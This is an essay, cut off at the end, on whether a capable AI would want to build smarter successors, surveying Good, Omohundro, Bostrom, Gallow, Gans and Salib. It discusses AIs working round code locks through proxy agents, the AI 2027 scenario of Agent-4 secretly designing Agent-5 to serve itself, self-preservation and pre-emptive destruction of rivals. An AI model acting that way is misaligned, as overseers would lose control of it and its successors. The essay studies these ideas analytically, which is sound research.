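# Whether a capable AI would want to build smarter successors, and what the comparison with raising children shows

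## The question, and a simple way to state the choice

An AI system that is good enough at machine-learning research could train another AI system more capable than itself. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether it would want to. The question matters because forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" assume that it would. The mathematician I. J. Good coined that phrase in 1965 for what follows once machines can design better machines. Some writers think a capable AI would build smarter systems by default, since intelligence helps with almost any goal. Others think it would hold back for the same reasons people give for not building such an AI in the first place. Still others point to parents, who have children with no guarantee of what those children will value.

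A case adapted from the law professor Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) makes the choice concrete. An AI runs a paper clip business and pursues one thing, more paper clips. It has computers, training code and enough skill to train a second AI that would be much better than itself at getting things done. If the new system also pursues paper clips, output soars. If it turns out to pursue something else, collecting steel for instance, then the first AI has made itself a stronger rival for the same metal, and probably one that it cannot switch off. Should it, by its own lights, go ahead? (Words like "want" and "pursue" are shorthand here for how the system behaves. Nothing in the argument needs it to have an inner life.)

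The new system in this story is a *successor*, meaning a more capable AI system that an existing AI builds, trains or turns itself into. The definition covers an AI that rewrites itself because it faces much the same decision as one that builds a separate machine. Either way, a more capable system will be acting afterwards, and it may not act as the present one would like. *Self-improvement* means an AI raising its own capability by either route, and *recursive self-improvement* means a chain in which each improved system produces the next, more capable one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise includes both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

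*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the maker's predicament "robust delegation". The maker has all the power because it decides what to make, yet the successor also has all the power because it is far more intelligent. This is the *control problem*, which is how to make sure that a more powerful agent does not act against its maker's interests. People usually pose it with humans as the makers, but the definition doesn't require the maker to be human.

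The case is less far-fetched than it was. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes using a single prompt, as an ordinary user, to ask an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements it tried and evaluated a range of them, apparently with some success. The result was still far weaker than the AI that made it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a freely downloadable model edited some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and then chose whether to submit or withdraw each edit. Over eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best one raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication, and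 neither case amounts to an AI producing a much more capable successor. In the second case, a system did decide whether to become a slightly different system, but it based the decision on a maths score, which gives no information about goals.

### Why a smarter system need not share its maker's goals

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paper clips might pursue steel as an instrumental goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses this distinction to state the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill for any end, so having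 more of it doesn't determine the agent's final goal.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom explicitly denies that it makes it easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. So a paper clip AI could in principle have a brilliant successor that loves paper clips, but the successor's intelligence wouldn't guarantee that it did.

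Some people reject the thesis, or at least its spirit. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, examines two objections. Müller and Cannon argue that a system better than humans at every kind of reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and so could see that paper clips are not worth devoting a universe to. Railton defends a similar view, citing evidence, partly from studies of psychopaths, that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of the world together. Dung answers that knowing what one ought to do is different from caring about it, so a system whose only final goal is making paper clips might write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to act on them.

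The other objection, which Dung takes from Häggström, comes from metaethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41% towards the link between judgment and motivation. Dung replies that the link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A machine could still announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, but on this view its announcement would not be a sincere judgment. He leaves open whether training can produce very broad competence from any reward, or whether some abilities come only with certain goals.

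If these objections are right, though, great intelligence would pull an AI's successor towards morality. A builder that cares only about paper clips would then lose out just as much as if its successor cared only about steel. Only a builder whose goals were already moral would have no reason to worry.

The thesis leaves open how often, in practice, systems end up with goals their makers didn't intend. *Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what its maker, human or AI, wanted it to pursue. Alignment can fail through *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The standard example, now dated, is a small neural network playing an arcade maze game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put keys and chests in the maze. The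 agent picked up a key by walking over it, and opened a chest by reaching it with a key, which used up the key. It earned reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys.

The researchers trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the picture of its key inventory in the corner of the screen.

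This happened because, where chests are plentiful, every key can open one, so an agent that seeks keys earns about the same reward as an agent that seeks chests. Keys also give a learner more frequent feedback. A follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), explains that levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish an agent that wants chests from one that also values keys for themselves, while levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly do. The reward was not faulty, but as far as behavior shows, the agent had come to treat an instrumental goal as a final one.

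Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal from its behavior, and they allow that other descriptions might fit. Misgeneralization is also not inevitable. In CoinRun, another of their games, the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere. But both changes required knowing that the coin's position should vary, and a maker training a system to do things the maker cannot do itself will often not know which variation matters.

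An AI building a successor could give it an exact copy of its own reward function, but that would not guarantee that the successor learned the same goal. The key-collecting agent also had the right reward function and still learned the wrong goal.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about this subject often slide between the following.

1. Would a capable AI want a smarter successor?
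2. Would that successor share the AI's goals?
3. Would either of them share human goals?

Any combination of answers is possible. An AI might want a successor but build it badly. It might also succeed in passing on its goal, but that goal might be terrible for people. The successor would then be aligned with the AI that built it, but both would be misaligned with people. Even an AI that people had aligned well might build a successor that drifts away from both the AI's goals and theirs.

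*Goal preservation* means that an agent acts so that its future self or its successor keeps its present final goals. *Value drift* is unintended change in an agent's goals over time or from one generation of systems to the next. Someone worried about humans losing control may hope for goal preservation or fear it, depending on the first system's goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore says that a revision should keep the authorized goals or change them only with human authorization. It adds that when a revised system chooses the next one, guarantees established for the earlier version need checking again.

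An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the question. Hao and Ho told five openly available language models to imagine having developed a much more capable successor, and to choose how to configure it. The unmodified models chose a successor that follows the human operator in 96% of answers, and one trained as their own continuation in 4%. In a separate scenario, the same models chose whether the successor would share their preferences or have different ones, and about 98% of answers favored shared preferences. These results are compatible, because a successor can obey an operator and still inherit its maker's preferences, but either result alone would be misleading. Both come from multiple-choice answers to hypothetical stories, given by models with no tools and no access to their weights. In both stories the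 model was already developing the successor, so the answers don't show whether it would have wanted one.

### The break-even rule

A little arithmetic helps keep the disagreements apart. The rule below is a deliberate simplification, put together for comparing the arguments and not taken from any of the works discussed. Score every outcome by the builder's present goals, and let

- V1 be the value of building an aligned successor,
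- Vm be the value of building a misaligned one,
- V0 be the value of building none,
- p be the chance that the successor comes out aligned.

Building then has an expected value of p × V1 + (1 − p) × Vm. It beats not building when that sum exceeds V0. As long as V1 is larger than Vm, rearranging gives

p > (V0 − Vm) / (V1 − Vm).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the chance of alignment above which building a successor serves the builder's goals better than not building. Suppose the paper clip AI values an aligned successor at 100, carrying on alone at 40 and a misaligned successor at 0. The threshold is then (40 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.4, so the AI should build if the chance of alignment is 50% but not if it is 30%.

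The claim that intelligence serves almost any goal is mostly a claim about V1. If V1 rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.04, so even a builder with poor odds would go ahead. The difficulty of alignment affects p, and therefore whether the builder's odds meet the threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold itself.

Whether the comparison with parents is sound makes a large practical difference, because it affects Vm. Parents do not generally regard a child who grows up with different values as a total loss. If an AI took a similar view of a successor with other goals and scored it at 30, the threshold would drop to 10/70, or about 0.14. At a score of 40 or above, the AI would build whatever the odds. If the misaligned successor would instead wreck what the builder had already achieved, a score of −100 might be fairer, and the threshold would rise to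 0.7.

Rivals can lower V0, because "building none" is worth less if somebody else builds one anyway. Conitzer shows this with two small games between companies or countries. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, which brings a benefit of 1 to whoever starts it and an expected damage of 1.5 to both. If its rival abstains, a player gets −0.5 by starting and 0 by abstaining, so it abstains. If the rival starts and a second process adds no further danger, abstaining gives −1.5 and joining gives −0.5, so the player joins. The technology is no safer than before, but the value of staying out has fallen from 0 to −1.5. If the damages add up instead, joining gives −2 and abstaining is the better choice. An appeal to rivals therefore needs a premise about whether one more builder makes things worse, and people who make the appeal do not always supply it.

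The rule judges outcomes by the builder's present goals, so it assumes the builder cares whether those goals survive. It also assumes that the AI makes the choice, though the people who own the computers may decide otherwise. And it covers only one successor and treats alignment as all or nothing. Over a chain of successors, the risk compounds. If each generation keeps its maker's goals with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and lost goals never return, the tenth successor has the original goals with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. A builder facing the 0.4 threshold would accept any one of those steps on its own, but would refuse the whole chain if only the final successor mattered.

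## The case that a capable AI would build smarter successors

The best-known argument that machines would build better machines comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. The argument does not address whether such a machine would want to design better ones.

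These premises are about what the machine could do, but the conclusion is about what would happen. Something has to set the machine to work on the design. If people order it to and it obeys, its own preferences hardly matter. If nobody does, it needs a reason of its own. (For today's systems, Conitzer considers even the "could" unsettled.)

### From ability to motive

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro supplied the missing reason in "The Basic AI Drives". As Omohundro (2008) set it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

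1. A capable AI takes the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one such action.
3. Some changes would leave it worse at meeting its goals, but others would help it to meet them over its entire future.
4. Because those benefits last, they can be huge, so the AI has a strong reason to look for such changes and make them.

None of the steps depends on the AI's goals, so if the argument works for an AI that wants to win at chess, it should also work for one that wants paper clips.

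Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that an efficiency improvement uses resources once and brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so the sooner the better. As an invented example, suppose the paper clip AI makes a million clips a year. A redesign would lose it 20,000 clips of production once, then raise output by 1%, or 10,000 clips a year. The AI would make up the loss in two years and be 80,000 clips ahead after ten. If building a successor that doubled output meant the same initial loss, the AI would make it up in about a week. But an AI that cared only about this year's output would turn down the 1% redesign, so the argument assumes that the AI's goal extends far enough into the future.

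The argument applies to building separate successors as well as to self-modification. In a 2008 talk, later published as a transcript, Omohundro considers ways of stopping an AI from improving itself (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Its designers might deny it access to its own code or give it a revulsion at changing that code. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to treat either measure as a problem to solve. It might, for example, build "proxy agents" to do the computations it cannot do itself. On this view, an AI barred from changing itself would still have a reason to build other agents.

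This reply works better against the locked code than against the revulsion. If the AI dislikes only editing its own code, it can still build a proxy. If one of its final goals is that no more capable system should exist, building a proxy would defeat that goal. Omohundro's definition of a "drive" allows for this exception, since a drive is a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it.

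### When more intelligence is not worth its cost

Bostrom makes a similar argument about intelligence. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many kinds of agent to pursue *cognitive enhancement*, an improvement in their own intelligence or rationality, as an instrumental goal. He also discusses the exceptions at length.

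The simplest exception is that intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing power to run, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need to be intelligent itself, but an AI that builds a more capable adviser to get that advice has still built a successor.

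In other exceptions, an agent might have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things, or it might stay as it is because of how others would respond. For example, an AI has a reason not to train a replacement if its owners would shut down any system they caught doing so.

Bostrom and Omohundro differ somewhat on how thoroughly an AI would improve itself. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore drive in circles forever. Other agents could exploit preferences like these, and he expects a self-improving AI to remove even weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet, if doing so takes few enough resources. Bostrom replies to arguments of this type that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. On his account, a system could remain a bit irrational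 indefinitely because the repair isn't worth the effort.

His strongest claim is about an agent that is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The agent's goals are also fairly unbounded, meaning it can always use more of what it wants. He says such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. This is much narrower than the claim that any capable AI would build a smarter one.

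An AI with a modest goal would not necessarily be content to stay as it is. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could spend further resources repeatedly checking the count. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent carries on as long as no other action is worth more to it. This is still a weak reason to build a successor, because an agent that already has nearly everything it wants would gain little from an aligned successor and could lose a lot to a misaligned one. Suppose carrying on alone is worth 99 to the agent, an aligned successor 100 and a misaligned one 0. By the break-even rule, it should build only if the chance of alignment exceeds 99%.

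Bostrom also lists reasons why a *singleton*, an agent powerful enough to have no serious rivals, might decline to develop a technology. If it is not certain to remain stable, it might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability, and a smarter successor could well be one of these. He also notes that a singleton lacks some of the reasons people now have for developing technology, such as arms races. So an AI that raced to become the first superintelligence might have less reason to hurry once it had won.

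### An AI fixes what it counts as a flaw

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies the general argument to current AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think today's systems can remake themselves at will, since these systems understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect that to change. An AI might learn to edit its weights, or work out how to make a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. Once AIs can improve themselves, they probably will, because being smarter helps them get whatever they want.

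Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will use the standards it already has to decide what counts as a flaw and fix that. This is their answer to the hope that a capable AI would notice its bad goals and correct them. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and is probably more dangerous. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably has no interest in learning to care about it.

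They add that such repairs could make things worse for people. Suppose engineers gave an AI something like human curiosity. On reflection, the AI might prefer to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. The AI would regard this as an improvement, though people might see it as a loss.

This argument is based on reasoning about agents, not on current systems' reports about themselves. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. The reply was that it would like to remember earlier conversations and understand emotion better. They give this answer no weight because language models will also generate claims that they are hungry.

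The curiosity example complicates the motive for building a successor. Unlike the paper clip AI, whose goal is clear, an AI with a jumble of drives has to decide which of them are goals to keep and which are defects to remove. Omohundro anticipated part of this problem in his talk. He says the designers of early systems may leave the goals implicit in complicated code, so a system that means to change itself will first want to make them explicit. Until then, it can't reliably tell whether a change is an improvement or a loss.

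*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), is a detailed fictional scenario set in the near future, which illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. A company sets an AI called Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the company's rules. Agent-4 is misaligned. It cares about succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI research, and treats the rules as a nuisance. In the branch where the company continues despite warning signs, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead. It hasn't settled what it wants in the long run, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

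Agent-5 is then aligned with Agent-4 but not with people. However, the story simply assumes that Agent-4 can pass on the aim it chose. Agent-4 also likes AI progress in the story, which gives it a reason to build better systems whether or not they help with anything else. A real AI trained to do AI research could develop a similar liking, and it might then build a successor even if the instrumental argument were wrong.

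### A strong tendency, or one reason among others

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes the most direct criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that greater intelligence would be useful to an AI if it had it from the claim that trying to get it would be rational, which writers on the subject often conflate. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take time and would likely fail. Likewise, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to make itself more intelligent.

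Gallow then asks whether the second claim holds for most possible goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He gives each way the world could turn out a random score for how well it satisfies her desires. No outcome has a higher expected score than any other, high and low scores are equally likely, and learning one score reveals nothing about the rest. Sia takes the action with the best expected score. If she faces a one-off choice between building a successor and not building one, the chance that she prefers building is exactly a half.

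With three or more options the odds can be uneven, and they favor actions that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can carry on as she is, change her line of business or enhance herself. The first two lead to one known outcome each, while enhancement leads to any of four equally likely ones. The expected score of enhancement is then an average of four random scores, which is less likely than a single score to be very high. If the scores follow a bell curve, enhancement comes out best about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36%. Gallow thinks that enhancement tends to leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what choices she will make once she is smarter. So the effect, if there is one, makes enhancement less likely, contrary to Bostrom's prediction, although in this example it is small.

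He also finds that Sia leans towards choices that allow her more choices later. This may seem to favor building a smarter successor, which would presumably have more options, but Gallow shows that the preference is odd. If Sia is offered either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again if she survives, she is more likely to start by playing, because playing can lead to further choices. It is also unclear whether a successor's choices should count as Sia's, since they would be useful to her only if the successor wanted what she wants.

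Drawing goals at random removes much of what makes the original argument plausible. Under Gallow's assumptions, we can't infer from Sia's love of a world with a trillion paper clips how she would rate a world with two trillion. So most of the agents in his sample don't have goals like "more paper clips" or "more wins at chess", which extra skill would obviously help them achieve. AI companies also don't draw goals at random. They train systems to do difficult tasks, and Gallow accepts as a fair concern that a system trained for a task may be especially likely to want to do it. He sets this aside because he is testing what follows from knowing nothing about an AI's goals. His result on that question is convincing, so anyone who predicts that an AI will build a successor needs to assume something about what it wants.

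Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense. He treats cognitive enhancement as one way for an agent to gain power to achieve its goals. Using a different formal model, he concludes that the claim that power helps with most goals contains some truth but may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a second factory or a better planning system gives an AI more power depends on what it is trying to make. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is close to Bostrom's special case.

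*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's point and suggests that whether some of these arguments succeed may depend on technical assumptions about how a system works. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more sympathetic to worries about AI seeking power, accept that the exact strength of such arguments is still under investigation. They also point out that wanting power to some extent is different from wanting it whatever it takes to get it.

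For an arbitrary AI, the usefulness of intelligence is one reason among others to build a smarter successor, and drawbacks or competing goals can outweigh it. The tendency to build one becomes strong when an AI has open-ended, long-term goals and could gain much more than it already has. Somebody might well give a machine such a goal, for example "Make as much money as possible."

### The premise about the builder's goals

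Even for that AI, the argument needs one more premise, which is that the builder can expect its goals to survive the change. Tarsney's model assumes this explicitly. He values each option on the supposition that the agent will go on pursuing the same goals afterwards. That is a reasonable way to assess an agent that buys a factory, but for one that is building a successor it assumes the answer to the hardest question. (Most of these writers also take it that a rational agent would try to keep its goals, which *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes.)

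Omohundro saw from the start that an AI might subtly change its goals while improving itself, and then behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its future. He expects it to deliberate carefully before changing itself, because the effects, good or bad, would last. He also thinks that an AI with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. If it doubts its copies, it has more reason to doubt a new system that is smarter than it is.

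## The case that a capable AI would hold back

People who worry about advanced AI usually advise its makers not to switch on a machine smarter than themselves until they know how to make it share their goals. An AI considering a successor has much the same reasons for caution. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a post on an online forum, argues that if alignment is hard, an AI that people build will probably have a goal they didn't intend. The AI may decide that more intelligence would help it reach that goal. But if it were about as intelligent as a person, it would realize that an improved version might be misaligned with the original, and it would not improve itself unless it could guarantee the result. The post concludes that a misaligned AI could not suddenly become much more intelligent unless it could also solve alignment for itself.

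According to another forum post, the arguments that alignment is hard don't depend on how intelligent the maker is, so they should convince an AI too. If they instead depend on how alien a machine's mind is to its human makers, then an AI that closely copied the workings of the human brain should be fairly safe, and the people who make these arguments should say so.

Neither post covers how much the AI could gain, and a guarantee is a demanding requirement. Joshua Gans, an economist, and Peter Salib, whose paper clip case opened this discussion, each developed the argument at length.

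### Gans's jungle

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the control problem as an extreme case of a problem economists know well, that of hiring an agent whose interests differ from one's own. The usual remedies are imperfect, and he thinks the only sure protection against a very powerful agent is never to give it the job. The paper later appeared as an economics working paper, Gans (2018), and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

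Gans borrows the "jungle" economy of Piccione and Rubinstein, which replaces the trade assumed in most economic models with force. Everyone can take everything that anyone weaker owns. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't band together. If an AI in this jungle is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

In Gans's model, however, a new AI starts with zero strength and must use resources to gain more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people own 10 tonnes of metal each, and that becoming strong enough to rob the next-strongest person always takes 6 tonnes. Every robbery leaves the AI 4 tonnes better off, so it continues until it has robbed all ten. If the amount needed instead rose from 2 tonnes to 4, 6 and so on, the AI would stop at the fifth person at the latest, and the strongest five would keep their metal. The AI also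 starts with no metal, so its first gain in strength must require none. Gans remarks that philosophers usually solve this problem by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades with them.

This much reproduces the usual fear. Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals.
- Gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power.

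The first rests on the division of labor. A system that tries to do everything will improve more slowly than one that delegates. According to Gans, Charles Babbage applied this idea to mental work as early as 1832.

He also defines exactly when switching on an AI creates a control problem. Three conditions must hold together:

1. The new AI's interests differ from its maker's.
2. It wants more resources than its maker, and everyone no stronger than its maker, own between them.
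3. It is stronger than its maker.

Now suppose the paper clip AI considers switching on a power specialist. The specialist always wants more power, and it will soon be stronger than its maker, whose own strength is zero. It will use everything it seizes to become stronger, which leaves no metal for paper clips. A rule that made it hand over anything it didn't need wouldn't help, because it would need everything. The paper clip AI can have paper clips only if the specialist stays off, so it doesn't switch it on.

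The AI in Gans's model would, however, build a research specialist, whose job might be to find a way of making paper clips out of wood. Because the specialist gathers no power, its maker can always withhold resources from it. The specialist would also refuse to switch on a power specialist, for the same reason as its maker. The AI therefore gets better at making paper clips but still has to buy its materials like everyone else, and Gans concludes that it can't leave people worse off.

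In terms of the break-even rule, Gans sets the chance that the power specialist is aligned at zero, so no prize could justify switching it on. In his blog post about the paper, Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he goes further and says the AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control, but that doesn't follow. If the AI expects to make a million paper clips on its own, a trillion with an obedient power specialist and none with a disobedient one, then a chance of obedience slightly above one in a million is enough to justify switching it on.

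### What happens if Gans's assumptions fail

Gans says his result could break down if the AI were able to specify a better goal, so that the specialist gathers resources, hands them over and then stops. He doubts that it would stop, because switching itself off is irreversible. As long as the specialist sees some chance that its maker will need it again or need more power, it has a reason to keep going. Bostrom's AI has the same problem with its 32 paper clips, which it can never finish counting. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but not to expect failure every time, which is what a probability of zero means.

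A more serious problem for the argument is that an AI might be able to gain power itself, without a separate specialist, and keep its original goal as it learns. In that case, the model's result is again that the AI takes everything. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans 2018), written for general readers, repeats that the optimistic conclusion depends on AIs having to rewrite themselves to improve. It adds that the greater risk may be the old-fashioned one of a person giving an AI the goal of acquiring power and the AI succeeding. The model doesn't rule this out, because it covers only AIs that want something other than power.

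A research specialist much smarter than its maker won't stay harmless if being really smart is itself a source of power. Gans suggests that it is in the same article, where he says that power could consist in an ability to persuade, and that anyone who finds this implausible hasn't thought enough about what being really smart means. A careful paper clip AI would then have to refuse to switch on the specialist as well, which would extend Gans's argument to nearly every smarter successor. A less careful AI would mistake the specialist for a safe tool and switch it on.

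Salib admires the paper, the only earlier formal academic treatment he could find of whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself, but he thinks its assumptions are too strong. He objects that Gans's AI can improve itself only through power specialists and can't solve alignment. The first objection is a little unfair, since Gans also includes research specialists. Salib intends his own argument to work without either assumption.

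### Bending and casting

Suppose the paper clip AI tries to make a loyal successor by reusing the objective function it was trained on, the formula that scored its performance. If that formula counts only the paper clips an AI makes itself, the successor will be a competitor, because each system will need the metal for its own score. Salib expects most formulas to be like this, because a system wouldn't learn much from a reward that arrived whenever anyone made a paper clip.

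The AI therefore tries something stricter and links the successor to the same formula, running on the same hardware, so that whatever scores as a success for one scores as a success for both. People can't do this with their own values, and it looks like an ideal form of alignment.

Salib answers that the first AI may not care about the formula. In training, it earned its reward by bending metal into paper clips, and it came to value the bending, like the agent that learned to value keys. It trains the successor on the same formula. Because it wants a more capable system, it has to let the successor look for better methods. The successor discovers that it can cast paper clips instead of bending them, earns large rewards, and comes to value casting above everything else.

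The factory's owner would be delighted to have more paper clips, but for the first AI the result is a disaster, because a stronger system is now using up metal that the first AI wanted to bend. The first AI would try to stop the successor, which would expect this and have good reason to destroy it first. The first AI would therefore serve its own goals better by never building the successor.

The example is a bit silly, and Salib says that real learned goals are unlikely to look so neat. But unlike the steel-collecting successor, it shows that the improvement itself can cause the misalignment. A successor that had to keep bending metal would not threaten its maker's goal, but it would also be less of an improvement. If a successor is free to discover new methods, it might come to value any of those methods for their own sake.

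He gives three reasons for expecting this to be the usual result of training by reward:

- Many goals go along with the intended one during training, so a learner's first rewards will probably come from pursuing one of the others, and more training then strengthens whatever it started with.
- Concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones, which gives an early advantage to learners that happen to have them.
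- Developers throw out systems that they catch going directly for the reward, for example by tampering with the scoring, and so select against the systems that care most about the formula.

These reasons suggest some mismatch between maker and successor, but they don't show that it will be total. An AI that valued paper clips a lot and bending them a little would lose something if its successor cast them instead, but it might still prefer a world full of cast paper clips to a modest pile of bent ones. In the break-even rule, the value of a misaligned successor would then be well above zero.

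The first AI could also set aside the formula and train the successor to want bending. To do that, it would have to find its own goal among billions of parameters, and when Salib was writing, nobody knew how to read a system's goals from its parameters. This obstacle would shrink if an AI could read its own goals much better than people can.

### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether a particular AI holds back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that a more capable system might have different goals and therefore be dangerous, and aligning the improved system so that it shares the original AI's goals. An AI that can improve itself will go ahead if it can't see the risk, but if it does see the risk, it will wait until it can align the result.

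Three abilities can appear in six orders. For each order, Salib rates the danger to people, asks what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely, and then rates the danger in such a world.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate | Moderate or high |
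| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself to the limit without a pause | High | Low |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it has the other two abilities | Low | Low |
| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |
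| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. Abilities usually appear in order of difficulty, just as a mathematics student will almost certainly prove Pythagoras's theorem before the Poincaré conjecture. (This assumes something like general ability, which he infers from the broad gains between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.) To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals, and that a better system might have different ones and be better at achieving them. Salib argues that to improve itself on purpose, an AI needs to know all of this, and also to know that it is an AI and be able to do frontier machine-learning research. Alignment comes last because aligned AIs are a rare kind of capable AI, so anyone trying to make one will find plenty of ways to make misaligned ones first.

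People fit this order. Most can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance AI, and none has solved alignment. GPT-4 also fit it when Salib was writing. It could explain why one AI might threaten another but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

Salib therefore predicts that when AIs reach roughly the level of an average person, progress will flatten out for a time instead of taking off, at least if the AIs have any say. They will see the danger and stop until they have solved alignment. People and AIs would then be working on an equally hard problem with about equal ability, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first. Salib says people could waste that chance by pushing AI past human level themselves, or by running millions of human-level AIs that are free to coordinate.

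The last column of the table is the most ingenious part of the paper and also, I'd suggest, would be the easiest to overrate.

 

Salib rates the danger as low in the scenarios where alignment comes before self-improvement. These scenarios are likely only if aligning an AI is easier than improving one. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should solve alignment very soon. But this assumes that alignment is equally hard for AIs and people. If it were easy for an AI and hard for people, the AI would solve it first and could build successors loyal to itself rather than to people.

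The orders in which alignment comes before seeing the risk require a stranger assumption, that systems become aligned without anyone trying. Salib considers whether capable minds might all arrive at the same moral truths, which would be good news if those truths suited people. Systems might instead become aligned with whoever made them, which would be bad news if the maker was a misaligned AI, but he finds it hard to think of a mechanism for this.

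### Improvement without foresight

The first row of the table, where an AI improves before it understands the danger, should worry Salib most. He thinks this case is unlikely because self-improvement requires that understanding. That is plausible for an agent that sets out to improve itself for its own reasons, but much less plausible for improvement in general. A system can try out changes, score each one and keep those that score higher without knowing what its own goals are. The model in the Rio Times story did roughly this when it kept or withdrew edits to its own weights according to a maths score.

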